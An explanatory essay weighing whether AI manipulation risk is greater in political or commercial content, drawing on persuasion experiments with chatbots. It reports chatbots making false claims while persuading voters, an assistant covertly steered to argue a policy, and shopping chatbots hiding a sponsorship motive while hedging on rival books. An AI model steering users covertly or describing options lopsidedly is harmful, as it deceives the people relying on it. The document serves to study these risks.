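# Is the risk of manipulation by AI greater in political or in commercial content?

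## What manipulation is, and what counts as political or commercial

AI manipulation occurs when an AI system changes what a person believes or does by weakening their ability to reason about it. Most of the concern is about chatbots, because whoever operates one can instruct it to promote a product, a party or an opinion. Some transparency rules for AI content cover political messages but leave out some or all commercial ones. Judging whether such rules overlook the larger harm requires defining manipulation, political content and commercial content, and then finding a way to compare the harm of a manipulated vote with that of a manipulated purchase.

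Steering means moving users towards an option that the operator chose before the conversation began. A health chatbot does this when a supplement maker pays its operator to have it recommend the maker's sleep tablets, and so does a chatbot that an election campaign sets up to win votes for a candidate. Steering can be open or secret, and it can leave the user better off, since a poor sleeper may need exactly those tablets and a voter may share the candidate's views.

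### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any influence, fair or unfair, that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's ability to reason, for example through deception, false urgency or hidden motives. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by a team largely from Google DeepMind, draws this distinction for AI. It defines a chatbot's output as manipulative when it meets three conditions: it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people do, believe or prefer; it exploits cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts for deciding quickly) or misrepresents information; and it does so in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Rational persuasion can change minds just as much, but it works by supplying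 relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

For their experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) invented a sleep tablet that puts 90% of users to sleep within 20 minutes and leaves 30% groggy for two or three hours the next morning. Suppose the health chatbot promotes that tablet. If its answer gives both figures and names the company behind the recommendation, the user has what she needs to decide, and the influence is rational persuasion. If it leaves out the grogginess and makes up a discount that ends at midnight, the influence is manipulation. Likewise, the campaign's chatbot can use rational persuasion by setting out the candidate's voting record, or manipulation by warning an anxious pensioner, without evidence, that the other party will stop her pension. False urgency and appeals to fear are among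 the eight manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues looked for in a model's replies.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction "is hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise while shaming the client's body. Omission is also hard to classify, because an answer that mentions only the 90% contains no false statement. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised 2026), allows that such an answer could be manipulative, since even accurate information in an advertisement might manipulate through the choice of what to include. Secrecy is a frequent sign of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in chatbots, contrasts reasons that a person can consciously evaluate with influence that often works covertly and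 obscures what the influencer wants.

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) disputes the idea that manipulation means bypassing reason. That definition misses cases such as peer pressure and charm, which do not seem to bypass anyone's rationality. It also wrongly includes innocent cases, such as when people accept the word of a credible witness without conscious deliberation. Secrecy also fails as a test, because manipulation can be obvious to its target, as when house-hunters know why a viewing smells of freshly baked cookies.

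On Klenk's "indifference" account, an influence is manipulative when it aims to have an effect and the aim of revealing reasons to the other person does not explain the choice of method. Klenk's political example is a campaign that uses AI to make an advertisement with images of "foreign" looking people, chosen because they stir up hatred that helps the campaign. The commercial counterpart is a customer service chatbot that its developers tune to increase sales. The account has an advantage with machines because it doesn't require an intention to trick anyone. If a website owner lets software test several designs and install whichever sells most, the winning design can be manipulative even if the owner never meant to trick a customer.

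The two accounts can classify true statements differently. Suppose the campaign team tests a thousand replies on voters, keeps the ones that win the most votes, and finds that these are accurate facts about the candidate's record. El-Sayed and colleagues would call this rational persuasion, since the voter gets relevant evidence and can think it over. Klenk would call it manipulation, because the team chose the facts for their effect and would have used something else if it had won more votes. Klenk's view is partly right, since a system tuned only for effect is accurate only when accuracy happens to work best, and that may change. But the test also covers much ordinary advertising and campaigning, where few people choose a slogan in order to reveal reasons, and a category that includes most of both domains is little help in comparing them. The process view, which looks at what happens to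 the listener's reasoning, separates cases better, though some in the middle are hard to judge.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is damage to the person's reasoning and autonomy while they are being influenced. Outcome harm occurs if the person ends up worse off as a result. Akbulut and colleagues treat process harm as present in every case of manipulation, but say outcome harm depends on whether the attempt succeeds and whether the change goes against the person's interest.

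Harm to a person's reasoning can occur without a harmful result, and a harmful result can occur without harm to reasoning. A man buys the sleep tablets because of the invented midnight deadline, sleeps well and is glad of them, although the deadline harmed his reasoning. A woman reads an honest account of the same tablets, reasons soundly and buys them, then reacts badly because of a condition nobody knew she had. El-Sayed and colleagues give a similar example of a parent who, on good advice, serves a child a nutritious meal without knowing about the child's allergy.

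They prefer to target the process of persuasion. Its outcomes vary from person to person in ways a developer cannot foresee. For example, a chatbot that talks people into counting calories helps one user and endangers another who is already underweight. Developers can inspect the method before release, and people agree more readily that a method is wrong than that an outcome is. People whose decision-making is weakened are also more likely to decide badly. Philosophers mostly share the intuition that the method matters in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any of them defend the claim that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target.

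A false deadline does the same thing to a person's reasoning whether it concerns a discount or the last day to register to vote. So if one domain carries the greater risk, the difference has to lie in how often manipulation happens there and what it leads to. Someone could argue that reasoning about public affairs deserves more protection than reasoning about purchases because other people have to live with the conclusions, but that is already an argument about outcomes. The two domains also differ in who is harmed. Akbulut and colleagues define a bad outcome by the target's self-interest, which fits a purchase well but a vote badly, because a single misguided vote does the voter almost no harm and any loss falls on the public.

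### Sender, purpose and subject

Political content consists of messages meant to influence votes, laws or opinion on public questions, whoever sends them. Commercial content consists of messages meant to bring about a purchase or another transaction that profits the sender. These definitions sort messages by purpose, but one could also sort them by sender (a party or a company) or by subject (taxes or tablets). All three tests give the same answer for the two chatbots, but they can give different answers for other messages.

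If an oil company runs an advertisement against a carbon tax, the advertisement is commercial when judged by its sender, a business, but political when judged by its subject, a public question, or its purpose, which is to stop a law. The company expects to profit if the tax fails, but the advertisement doesn't ask anyone to buy anything. If the same company advertises "climate-friendly" petrol, the subject is still the climate, but the purpose is to make a sale.

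A campaign might also pay a beauty influencer to publish a joke that makes its candidate look likeable. The joke isn't political by the subject test, because it doesn't concern policy. The result of the sender test depends on whether the sender is the influencer, who advertises for a living, or the campaign that pays. The two also have different purposes, since the influencer wants the fee and the campaign wants votes. The purpose that counts is that of the party that ordered the message, so the joke is political. Michael Bloomberg's 2020 campaign for the US presidency did something similar when it paid the owners of popular Instagram accounts to post jokes about him.

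Of the three tests, purpose gives the most sensible answers in these cases, but it is the hardest to observe, so lawmakers tend to combine it with the others. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025 according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, combines a sender test and a purpose test. According to PPC Land's *European Commission releases implementation guidance for political advertising rules*, its definition covers messages by, for or on behalf of political actors, unless they are purely private or commercial, and also messages "liable and designed to influence" an election, voting behaviour or the making of laws and regulations. On that wording, the influencer's joke should count because of who pays for it, and the oil company's advertisement because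 of its purpose. Simon, in *We Need More Clarity on the Definition of Political Advertisement*, warned that the vague language could cover advocacy campaigns and civic discussions by ordinary associations. American courts draw their own line, which determines how far a government may regulate speech on either side.

### Three positions and four quantities

People worried about manipulation in politics and commerce long before AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces concern about manipulative rulers back to ancient Greece, and quotes the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who in 1958 called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire". Advertising's defenders include Robert Arrington, who argued in 1982 that it very seldom manipulates anyone, and Michael Phillips, who argued in 1997 that its critics vastly overestimate its power.

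The current dispute has three positions. Some hold that the greater risk is political, because an election result binds everyone, including people who never spoke to a chatbot, and can't be reversed the way a purchase can be refunded. Others hold that it is commercial, because people buy things far more often than they vote and sellers earn money each time manipulation works, which gives companies a constant incentive to build systems that manipulate. A third group rejects the division between political and commercial risk, because the damage depends on the method and on how much the person stands to lose. On this view, a lie about a medicine belongs in the same category as a lie about a ballot.

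Judging between these views requires four quantities: how many people the messages reach, what share of them act differently as a result, how much is lost for each person who does, and how far the loss can be undone. The share must exclude people who would have bought the tablets or backed the candidate anyway, so experiments need a comparison group. The loss from a useless tablet is its price and perhaps some morning grogginess. The loss from changed votes depends on whether there are enough of them to alter the result, and if there are, the public must wait until the next election to reverse it.

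A purchase sounds easier to undo, but the buyer has to want to undo it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book, in some groups with a chatbot that promoted certain titles. The researchers offered them a dollar to give the book up, then revealed which titles were sponsored and made the offer again. Most of those who had kept their book the first time still kept it. The experiment cannot show whether they liked the book, in which case there was little loss to undo, or were defending a choice that was not entirely their own.

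### Percentage points and odds ratios

Researchers mainly report changes in people's choices either in percentage points, which are the difference between two percentages, or as a relative change, which is that difference as a percentage of the starting figure. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 22.4% of people picked a sponsored book when they used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles near the top, and 61.2% did so when the chatbot had instructions to talk them into one. The second share is 38.8 percentage points higher, or 173% higher in relative terms, and the two figures are easy to mistake for different findings.

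An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's, where the odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. Akbulut and colleagues counted how many people switched from one health supplement to its rival. Of 492 people who talked to a chatbot instructed to use manipulative cues, 271 switched and 221 did not, so the odds were 271/221, or 1.23. Of 505 people who read printed-style cards on a screen, 234 switched and 271 did not, so the odds were 0.86. The odds ratio is 1.23 divided by 0.86, or 1.42. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

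The shares who switched were 55.1% and 46.3%, a gap of 8.7 points, so 19% more people switched, not the 42% that an odds ratio of 1.42 might suggest. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) explains that an odds ratio always overstates an effect in this way, and more so as the event becomes more common. The e-book result converts to an odds ratio of about 5.5, although only 2.7 times as many people chose a sponsored title. An odds ratio also doesn't show how many people would have switched anyway. If only 1 person in 100 would have switched without the chatbot, a ratio of 1.42 would add less than half a percentage point.

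Neither measure detects manipulation itself. Akbulut and colleagues call theirs "persuasive efficacy" because people may have switched in response to a manipulative cue or a fair argument in the same conversation. The cards also favoured one of the supplements, so the 1.42 is the chatbot's advantage over one-sided reading material.

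## How far AI changes political opinions and votes

In most experiments on AI and political opinion, people rate a policy or a candidate, chat with a chatbot instructed to change their mind, and give a second rating. Researchers compare the change with that of people who had a neutral chat or whose chatbot argued for the other side. A conversation of under ten minutes typically moves opinion on a policy by about ten points on a 100-point scale, and opinion on a US presidential candidate by two to four. The large experiments recorded people's stated opinions and intentions, not how they voted.

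### The large conversation experiments

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study, by a team from the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they recruited 76,977 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each chatbot ran on one of 19 language models and argued for one of 707 political positions, on subjects such as housing, immigration and tax. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. People could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

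The average version of the chatbot raised agreement by 9.4 points. The most persuasive model without extra training, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, raised it by 11.8. For a chatbot that combined the best model, instructions, training and tailoring, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated an increase of 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out partway, depending on the experiment, and the results were much the same when the researchers assumed that none of the dropouts had changed their minds.

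A point on this scale measures strength of agreement, so it does not translate directly into votes. A ten-point rise in everyone's rating of a rail plan would gain the plan no supporters if they all started at 30, but would turn them all into supporters if they started at 45, because they would cross the midpoint of 50.

Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates instead of policies in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 0–100 scale and, according to Science in Poland, also said how likely they were to vote. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random. The researchers instructed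 the chatbots to stay polite and factual and to fit their arguments to the person's stated preferences. Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the gain for the chatbot's candidate at two to three points in their commentary on the study, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The gain was larger when the chatbot discussed policies than when it discussed personality, and larger among the candidate's opponents than among existing supporters.

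The team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland and found bigger effects. Lin reports in *Governing AI Persuasion* that 1 in 11 Canadians who talked to a chatbot supporting Mark Carney switched their stated vote to him, and that 1 in 13 switched to Pierre Poilievre after talking to a chatbot supporting him. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs moved opinion by more than ten points. The effects probably varied because some views were more settled than others. Most Americans had held an opinion of Trump for years, while far fewer had one about psychedelics.

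### What an advertisement achieves

Press accounts of these results often say that a chatbot is several times as persuasive as a political advertisement. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the effect of an advertisement. The comparison, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, is with the average effect of advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, so an advertisement moves opinion by about one point in a hundred.

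Other estimates of advertising's effect fall in the same range. Vargiu and Nai say that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, citing Kalla and Broockman's 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments on campaign contact. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck reported in 2020, from 59 randomised experiments, that advertisements have small effects regardless of the message, the sender or the audience. Lin gives a range of 0.5 to 2 points.

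These comparisons take the chatbot's effect from one study and the advertisement's from another, with different participants and different questions. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested both in one experiment with 12,988 people. Some watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that a state charges its residents. Others discussed the proposal with a chatbot. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3, one and a half times as much. A technical fault left the minimum wage video blank, so the researchers used an estimate from their earlier work, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. On that estimate, the chatbots' effect was 2.3 times the video's.

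That earlier experiment, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), tested an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against real campaign advertisements and found no significant difference. Newer models have therefore become more persuasive than the advertisements, though people also spend more time on the conversations. The median conversation gave participants 614 words to read, more than fits in a one-minute video.

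The video advertisement moved 13 people in 100 in a survey, but messages of its type move fewer than 1 in 100 in an election. Part of the gap arises because college fees for immigrants are a less familiar question than the choice of a president. The rest presumably comes from things a survey removes, such as rival messages, distraction and the weeks before polling day. These would weaken a chatbot's effect too, so the other survey results may also overstate the effect on an election.

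Campaigns also send people to talk to voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with 19 professional canvassers hired from a British fundraising firm, most of whom had held thousands of conversations. In typed conversations about policy, the canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the chatbots moved it 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. Canvassers normally work face to face, so the study compares persuasion in text, without the canvassers' usual voice and presence.

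### Why the chatbots persuade

The most persuasive chatbots put many checkable claims into each conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly gave their chatbots one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values, or simply told them to be as persuasive as they could. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points. The plain instruction moved it by 8.3 points, and moral appeals moved it by less than that. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

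Computers can write such claims much faster than people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tested their chatbots against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a £1,000 prize, but they moved opinion by 4.6 points less than the chatbots did. Their replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the chatbots sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human message length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had since trained against the unrestricted version.

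Unlike a leaflet, a campaign's chatbot can respond to a voter's particular concerns. If she says she likes the candidate's rail plan but fears higher fares, the next reply can address fares. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared full conversations with a single 200-word message by the same model, and the conversations moved opinion about three points further. Some of that gain must come from the extra text. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than one generic message, but a modest experiment could miss a three-point difference.

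Chatbots seem to persuade people less when they argue with them. Chen and colleagues rated 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies and found smaller changes of opinion in those where the chatbot challenged or rebutted the person. This does not establish that rebuttal makes a chatbot less persuasive, because a chatbot may rebut most when its listener is already resisting.

Developers can also train a model to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a given reply would shift the listener. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that freely available models achieved without it. It raised one model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added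 only 0.6 points to commercial models, which were already strong. A tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model adds an estimated 1.6 points, less than the method added to freely available models. Teaching models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations added almost nothing.

Studies disagree about how far facts explain these effects. Chen and colleagues gave newer models the same instruction to use facts and found no overall gain. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 but nearly halved the effect of GPT-5, from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. In their ratings, using named sources and numbers was unrelated to how far people moved, while urging people to do something, such as sign a petition or call a representative, had the closest link. In the debater study, by contrast, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The two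 results are compatible if recent models already make many claims without prompting, so that telling them to add facts changes little or makes an effective reply worse. The number of claims remains the best-supported explanation for changes of opinion, but it explains much less about what people do.

### Why tailoring added little

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a chatbot became only slightly more persuasive when its arguments were tailored to each person, as many people fear AI will do to voters. They told the chatbot the person's starting opinion and the reasons behind it, trained models on conversations together with details such as age, income and party, and trained the reply-scoring model on the same details. Together these three methods raised the effect by 0.43 points, on top of 8.5 without tailoring, and no single method added more than one point.

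Tailoring helps only if people respond differently to the same message, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes that assumption as disputed. If a statistic about hospital waiting times moves pensioners and students by similar amounts, a campaign gains little from knowing which group it is addressing. The figures from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that people do respond similarly. Argyle and colleagues found that messages customised to the individual were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

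The comparison also understates how much conversation itself tailors replies to each person. Even the chatbot without personal data responds to what the person types, so its replies fit her to some extent. The small figure measures only what personal data adds to that.

### Why accuracy fell

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had an AI model with web access check 466,769 claims made by AI models, and compared a sample of its verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers, who largely agreed. The checking model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The share was lower for the most persuasive versions. For GPT-4o's March 2025 version, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version and about 13 percentage points less accurate, although the two were thought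 to be the same size.

The average chatbot made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate. The most persuasive combination made 22.5 claims, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. It also made about 16 accurate claims, more than three times as many as the average chatbot.

The falsehoods look like a by-product of the demand for more claims. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. Once they controlled for the total number of claims, they found no link between the number of false claims and persuasion. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, a co-author of both this study and Lin's, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A chatbot that must supply twenty-odd facts in favour of a policy probably runs out of solid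 ones and adds weaker ones.

Listeners rarely notice the errors. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. On this evidence, a right-leaning party using these systems would tell voters more falsehoods than a left-leaning party, even if both instructed their chatbots to stick to the facts. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots moved opponents of two liberal policies towards supporting them about twice as far as they moved supporters towards opposing them. This difference may come from the listeners rather than the models, because the people on each side were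 different.

### What lasts, and what people do

A month after the conversation, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained in the British study, and about a third remained in the American one. If a third also remained among the likely Trump voters who had moved 3.9 points towards Harris, they kept a little over one point. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. Some participants must really have changed their minds, since people who had only told the researchers what they wanted to hear would have little reason to repeat it months later. But because most of the effect fades, a campaign would still have to talk to people close to polling day, or more than once.

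People's actions can also differ from what they say. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people in the UK to consider signing one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and pressed the button. Conversations with a chatbot raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

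The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The instruction to supply facts about the issue was among the best at changing minds and the worst of eight strategies at getting people to sign, though it still added 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies added 23.7. The people who changed their minds had mainly opposed the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with it. The second effect may be more useful to a party, which also loses votes when its supporters stay at home. But signing takes a minute and carries no risk, so it is much easier than registering, travelling to a polling station and voting.

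People in these experiments also knew that the chatbot would argue with them. Nature Asia notes that participants in Lin's study were aware it would try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested hidden persuasion during ordinary use. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for a month. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's own view of a universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally in a conversation. The others kept the normal assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

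The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers differ), and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. When opinions were treated as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted 21 people in 100 and the hidden campaign shifted one, a change the researchers could not distinguish from zero. On a five-point scale, the hidden campaign's effect was about the size of an advertisement's effect on how people rate a candidate.

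The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen. When basic income did come up, the sentences that named it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open debate. People who did encounter the argument shifted their views by only 0.068 standard deviations. On average, users of the altered assistant rated it as more biased than the control group rated theirs, and were less willing to keep using it.

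Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Their trial supports this conclusion for cases where a company secretly adjusts a general assistant with a short, cautious instruction. It is weaker evidence about a company that trains the model itself to persuade, or a party that runs an openly partisan chatbot and can get voters to use it.

### Whether this is manipulation

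A chatbot that gives a voter true and relevant facts is using rational persuasion under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, even if it changes her views a lot. A false claim misrepresents information and gives her a worse basis for deciding, whether or not anyone meant to deceive her. Most of what the chatbots said in these experiments was accurate, and so fair by this test. But the average conversation contained about one false claim, the most persuasive conversations contained several, and people could not tell which claims were false.

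Even accurate claims can be a problem when there are too many to weigh. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer several explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to the listener. Both are consistent with a listener who is reasoning. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without examining it, and a chatbot that relies on this shortcut is manipulating them even if every item is true. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The follow-up gives a small reason to doubt that people use this shortcut. Opinions adopted without much thought tend to fade faster, but those the chatbots produced lasted at least as well as those the human persuaders produced.

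Klenk's account is stricter. It would count nearly every chatbot in these studies as manipulative, including the accurate ones, because a chatbot told to be as persuasive as possible uses facts for their persuasive effect.

Hidden motives are the clearest case of manipulation under either definition, but the only one of these experiments built around a hidden motive had the smallest effect. The effects of ten or twenty points come from conversations in which people knew the chatbot's purpose and heard mostly true claims. They reflect how far a chatbot can move opinion by arguing openly, so they are a poor estimate of how much manipulation adds. A chatbot instructed to make up facts was no more persuasive.

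## How far AI steers purchases and keeps customers

An everyday AI assistant that spent eight weeks covertly trying to persuade American voters about a basic income changed the views of about one in 100, if any. In a shopping experiment, chatbots with an undisclosed motive changed the choices of 39 people in 100. Part of the difference comes from the setting. The voters' assistant had to wait for a conversation in which basic income would fit, whereas a shopper asks the chatbot what to buy and lets it pick and describe the options. Shoppers are also unlikely to have a firm opinion about a novel they have never heard of.

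### Choosing an e-book

Salvi and colleagues ran the shopping experiment in January and February 2026 with 2,012 Americans who read e-books at least one or two days a week. Each person picked one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles priced between $2.99 and $10. Software randomly marked one in five of the books on display as sponsored, so sponsored books were as good as the others on average. A person who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

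The researchers randomly assigned participants to five ways of shopping. The first group used an ordinary search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The second talked to a chatbot that showed five books at a time, put the sponsored one first and described them all neutrally. The third talked to the same chatbot, but it was told to persuade them to take a sponsored book. In the fourth group, the chatbot was also told to hide this purpose. The fifth saw a warning and labels on the sponsored books, which reduced the effect only slightly. Each chatbot ran on one of five models: GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic), Gemini 3 Pro (Google), DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b (Alibaba).

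| How people shopped, without labels | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Fall in the share keeping their book after learning of the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | 1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | 3.2 points |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about 5 points |
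| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about 5 points |

Placement alone had almost no effect. The search page's 22.4% is statistically indistinguishable from the 20% expected by chance, and the neutral chatbot's small lead over the search page could also be chance. The instruction to persuade made the difference. If it put nobody off a sponsored book, it won over half of the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored one (38.8 of every 77.6). Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models, though with only about 80 people per model in each group, they would have detected only large ones. All five could clearly persuade people to choose sponsored books.

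To measure detection, the researchers asked people afterwards whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. The scores are low because few people noticed bias. Of those who talked to the persuading chatbot, 22.3% reported bias, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. With the concealing chatbot, 14.6% reported bias, and 68% of the books they named were sponsored.

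When the chatbot tried to hide its purpose, the share of people who noticed it roughly halved, but the share choosing a sponsored book also fell by a third. A seller may not think hiding it is worthwhile, since more than three-quarters of people noticed nothing even when the chatbot made no special effort to do so.

### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

In a pilot, almost everyone offered two dollars in place of the book took the money. When the offer was one dollar, between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book. Salvi and colleagues had predicted that chatbots would make people more willing to keep their books, but the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. People who used a chatbot enjoyed the experience more than those who searched, but were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it soon.

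Salvi and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign of real conviction, because people who had been pushed into an unwanted book would have given it up more readily. But the rates could also be similar because most people did not want any of the books very much, with or without steering. About two in three gave up their book for one dollar, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. The test was therefore unlikely to show that steering gave people worse books, even if it did.

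Some people changed their minds when they learned about the sponsorship. In the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points between the first offer and the one after the disclosure. About 35 in 100 had kept a book at first, so about one in seven of them gave it up. The book had not changed, so these people either objected to how they had come to choose it or no longer trusted the praise. Among people who had used an ordinary search, the fall was too small to distinguish from zero.

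### Underselling the alternatives

Salvi and colleagues sorted the chatbots' sales methods into eleven strategies, six for promoting a book and five for disparaging one. Three AI models labelled every book description in 1,207 conversations, and a strategy counted only if all three found it.

The persuading chatbots praised almost every sponsored book. They used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others. They were also 65 points more likely to link a sponsored book to the reader's tastes, and 43 points more likely to make an impressive claim about its reception that the catalogue didn't support. Provably false praise was rare, at 3 points. They added caveats to unsponsored books 55 points more often and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer.

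Suppose a reader asks a chatbot for a tense family drama. The chatbot spends a paragraph on a sponsored novel, explaining why the book suits someone who loved the last one she mentioned. It calls another novel slow in places and describes a third only as a family story set in Ohio. Each statement may be true, but the comparison misleads her because the chatbot looked for faults in only some of the books.

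This uneven treatment predicted success better than praise did. Readers were about 21 points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot hedged about every unsponsored book and no sponsored one than when it treated them alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for appeals to personal taste. Superlatives had no measurable link with success, but praise may still work, because the chatbots used superlatives so consistently that there were few conversations without them to compare. The links may also not be causal, since the chatbots chose their methods during each conversation, and readers who were easy to sway may have prompted more hedging.

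The concealing chatbots cut back most on the crudest of these methods. The gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, while the gap in caveats shrank only from 55 to 38. Appeals to personal taste fell by half. Changes in strategy statistically account for 57% of the chatbots' loss in persuasiveness.

In the British political experiments, chatbots were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. In the e-book experiment, chatbots described sponsored books in less analytical language than other books. A shopper who asks a chatbot for help choosing lets it control the comparison, so it can influence the choice without making an argument.

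### How far the e-book result reaches

The books were cheap, and the participants were not spending their own money. The chatbot offered the five titles that best matched each request, so the options were nearly equal and a reader lost little by taking the sponsored one. People may be harder to steer between two mortgages than between two similar thrillers. The participants also had only one session and were told not to look the books up elsewhere, which removed an ordinary defence.

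The experiment could also understate the effect because the researchers sponsored books at random, whereas a real advertiser would pay to reach people likely to want the product. Repeated use might build trust in the chatbot, though it might equally make people suspicious. Persuasion redirected 39 choices in 100, which is strong evidence about choices between similar products but weak evidence about how much money buyers lose, because when the sponsored book is as good as the one it displaces, most of the loss falls on the other book's seller.

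One of the researchers, Horta Ribeiro, had received a grant from eBay for work on ethical practices in AI shopping, but the team used no eBay money for this experiment.

### Steering that people notice

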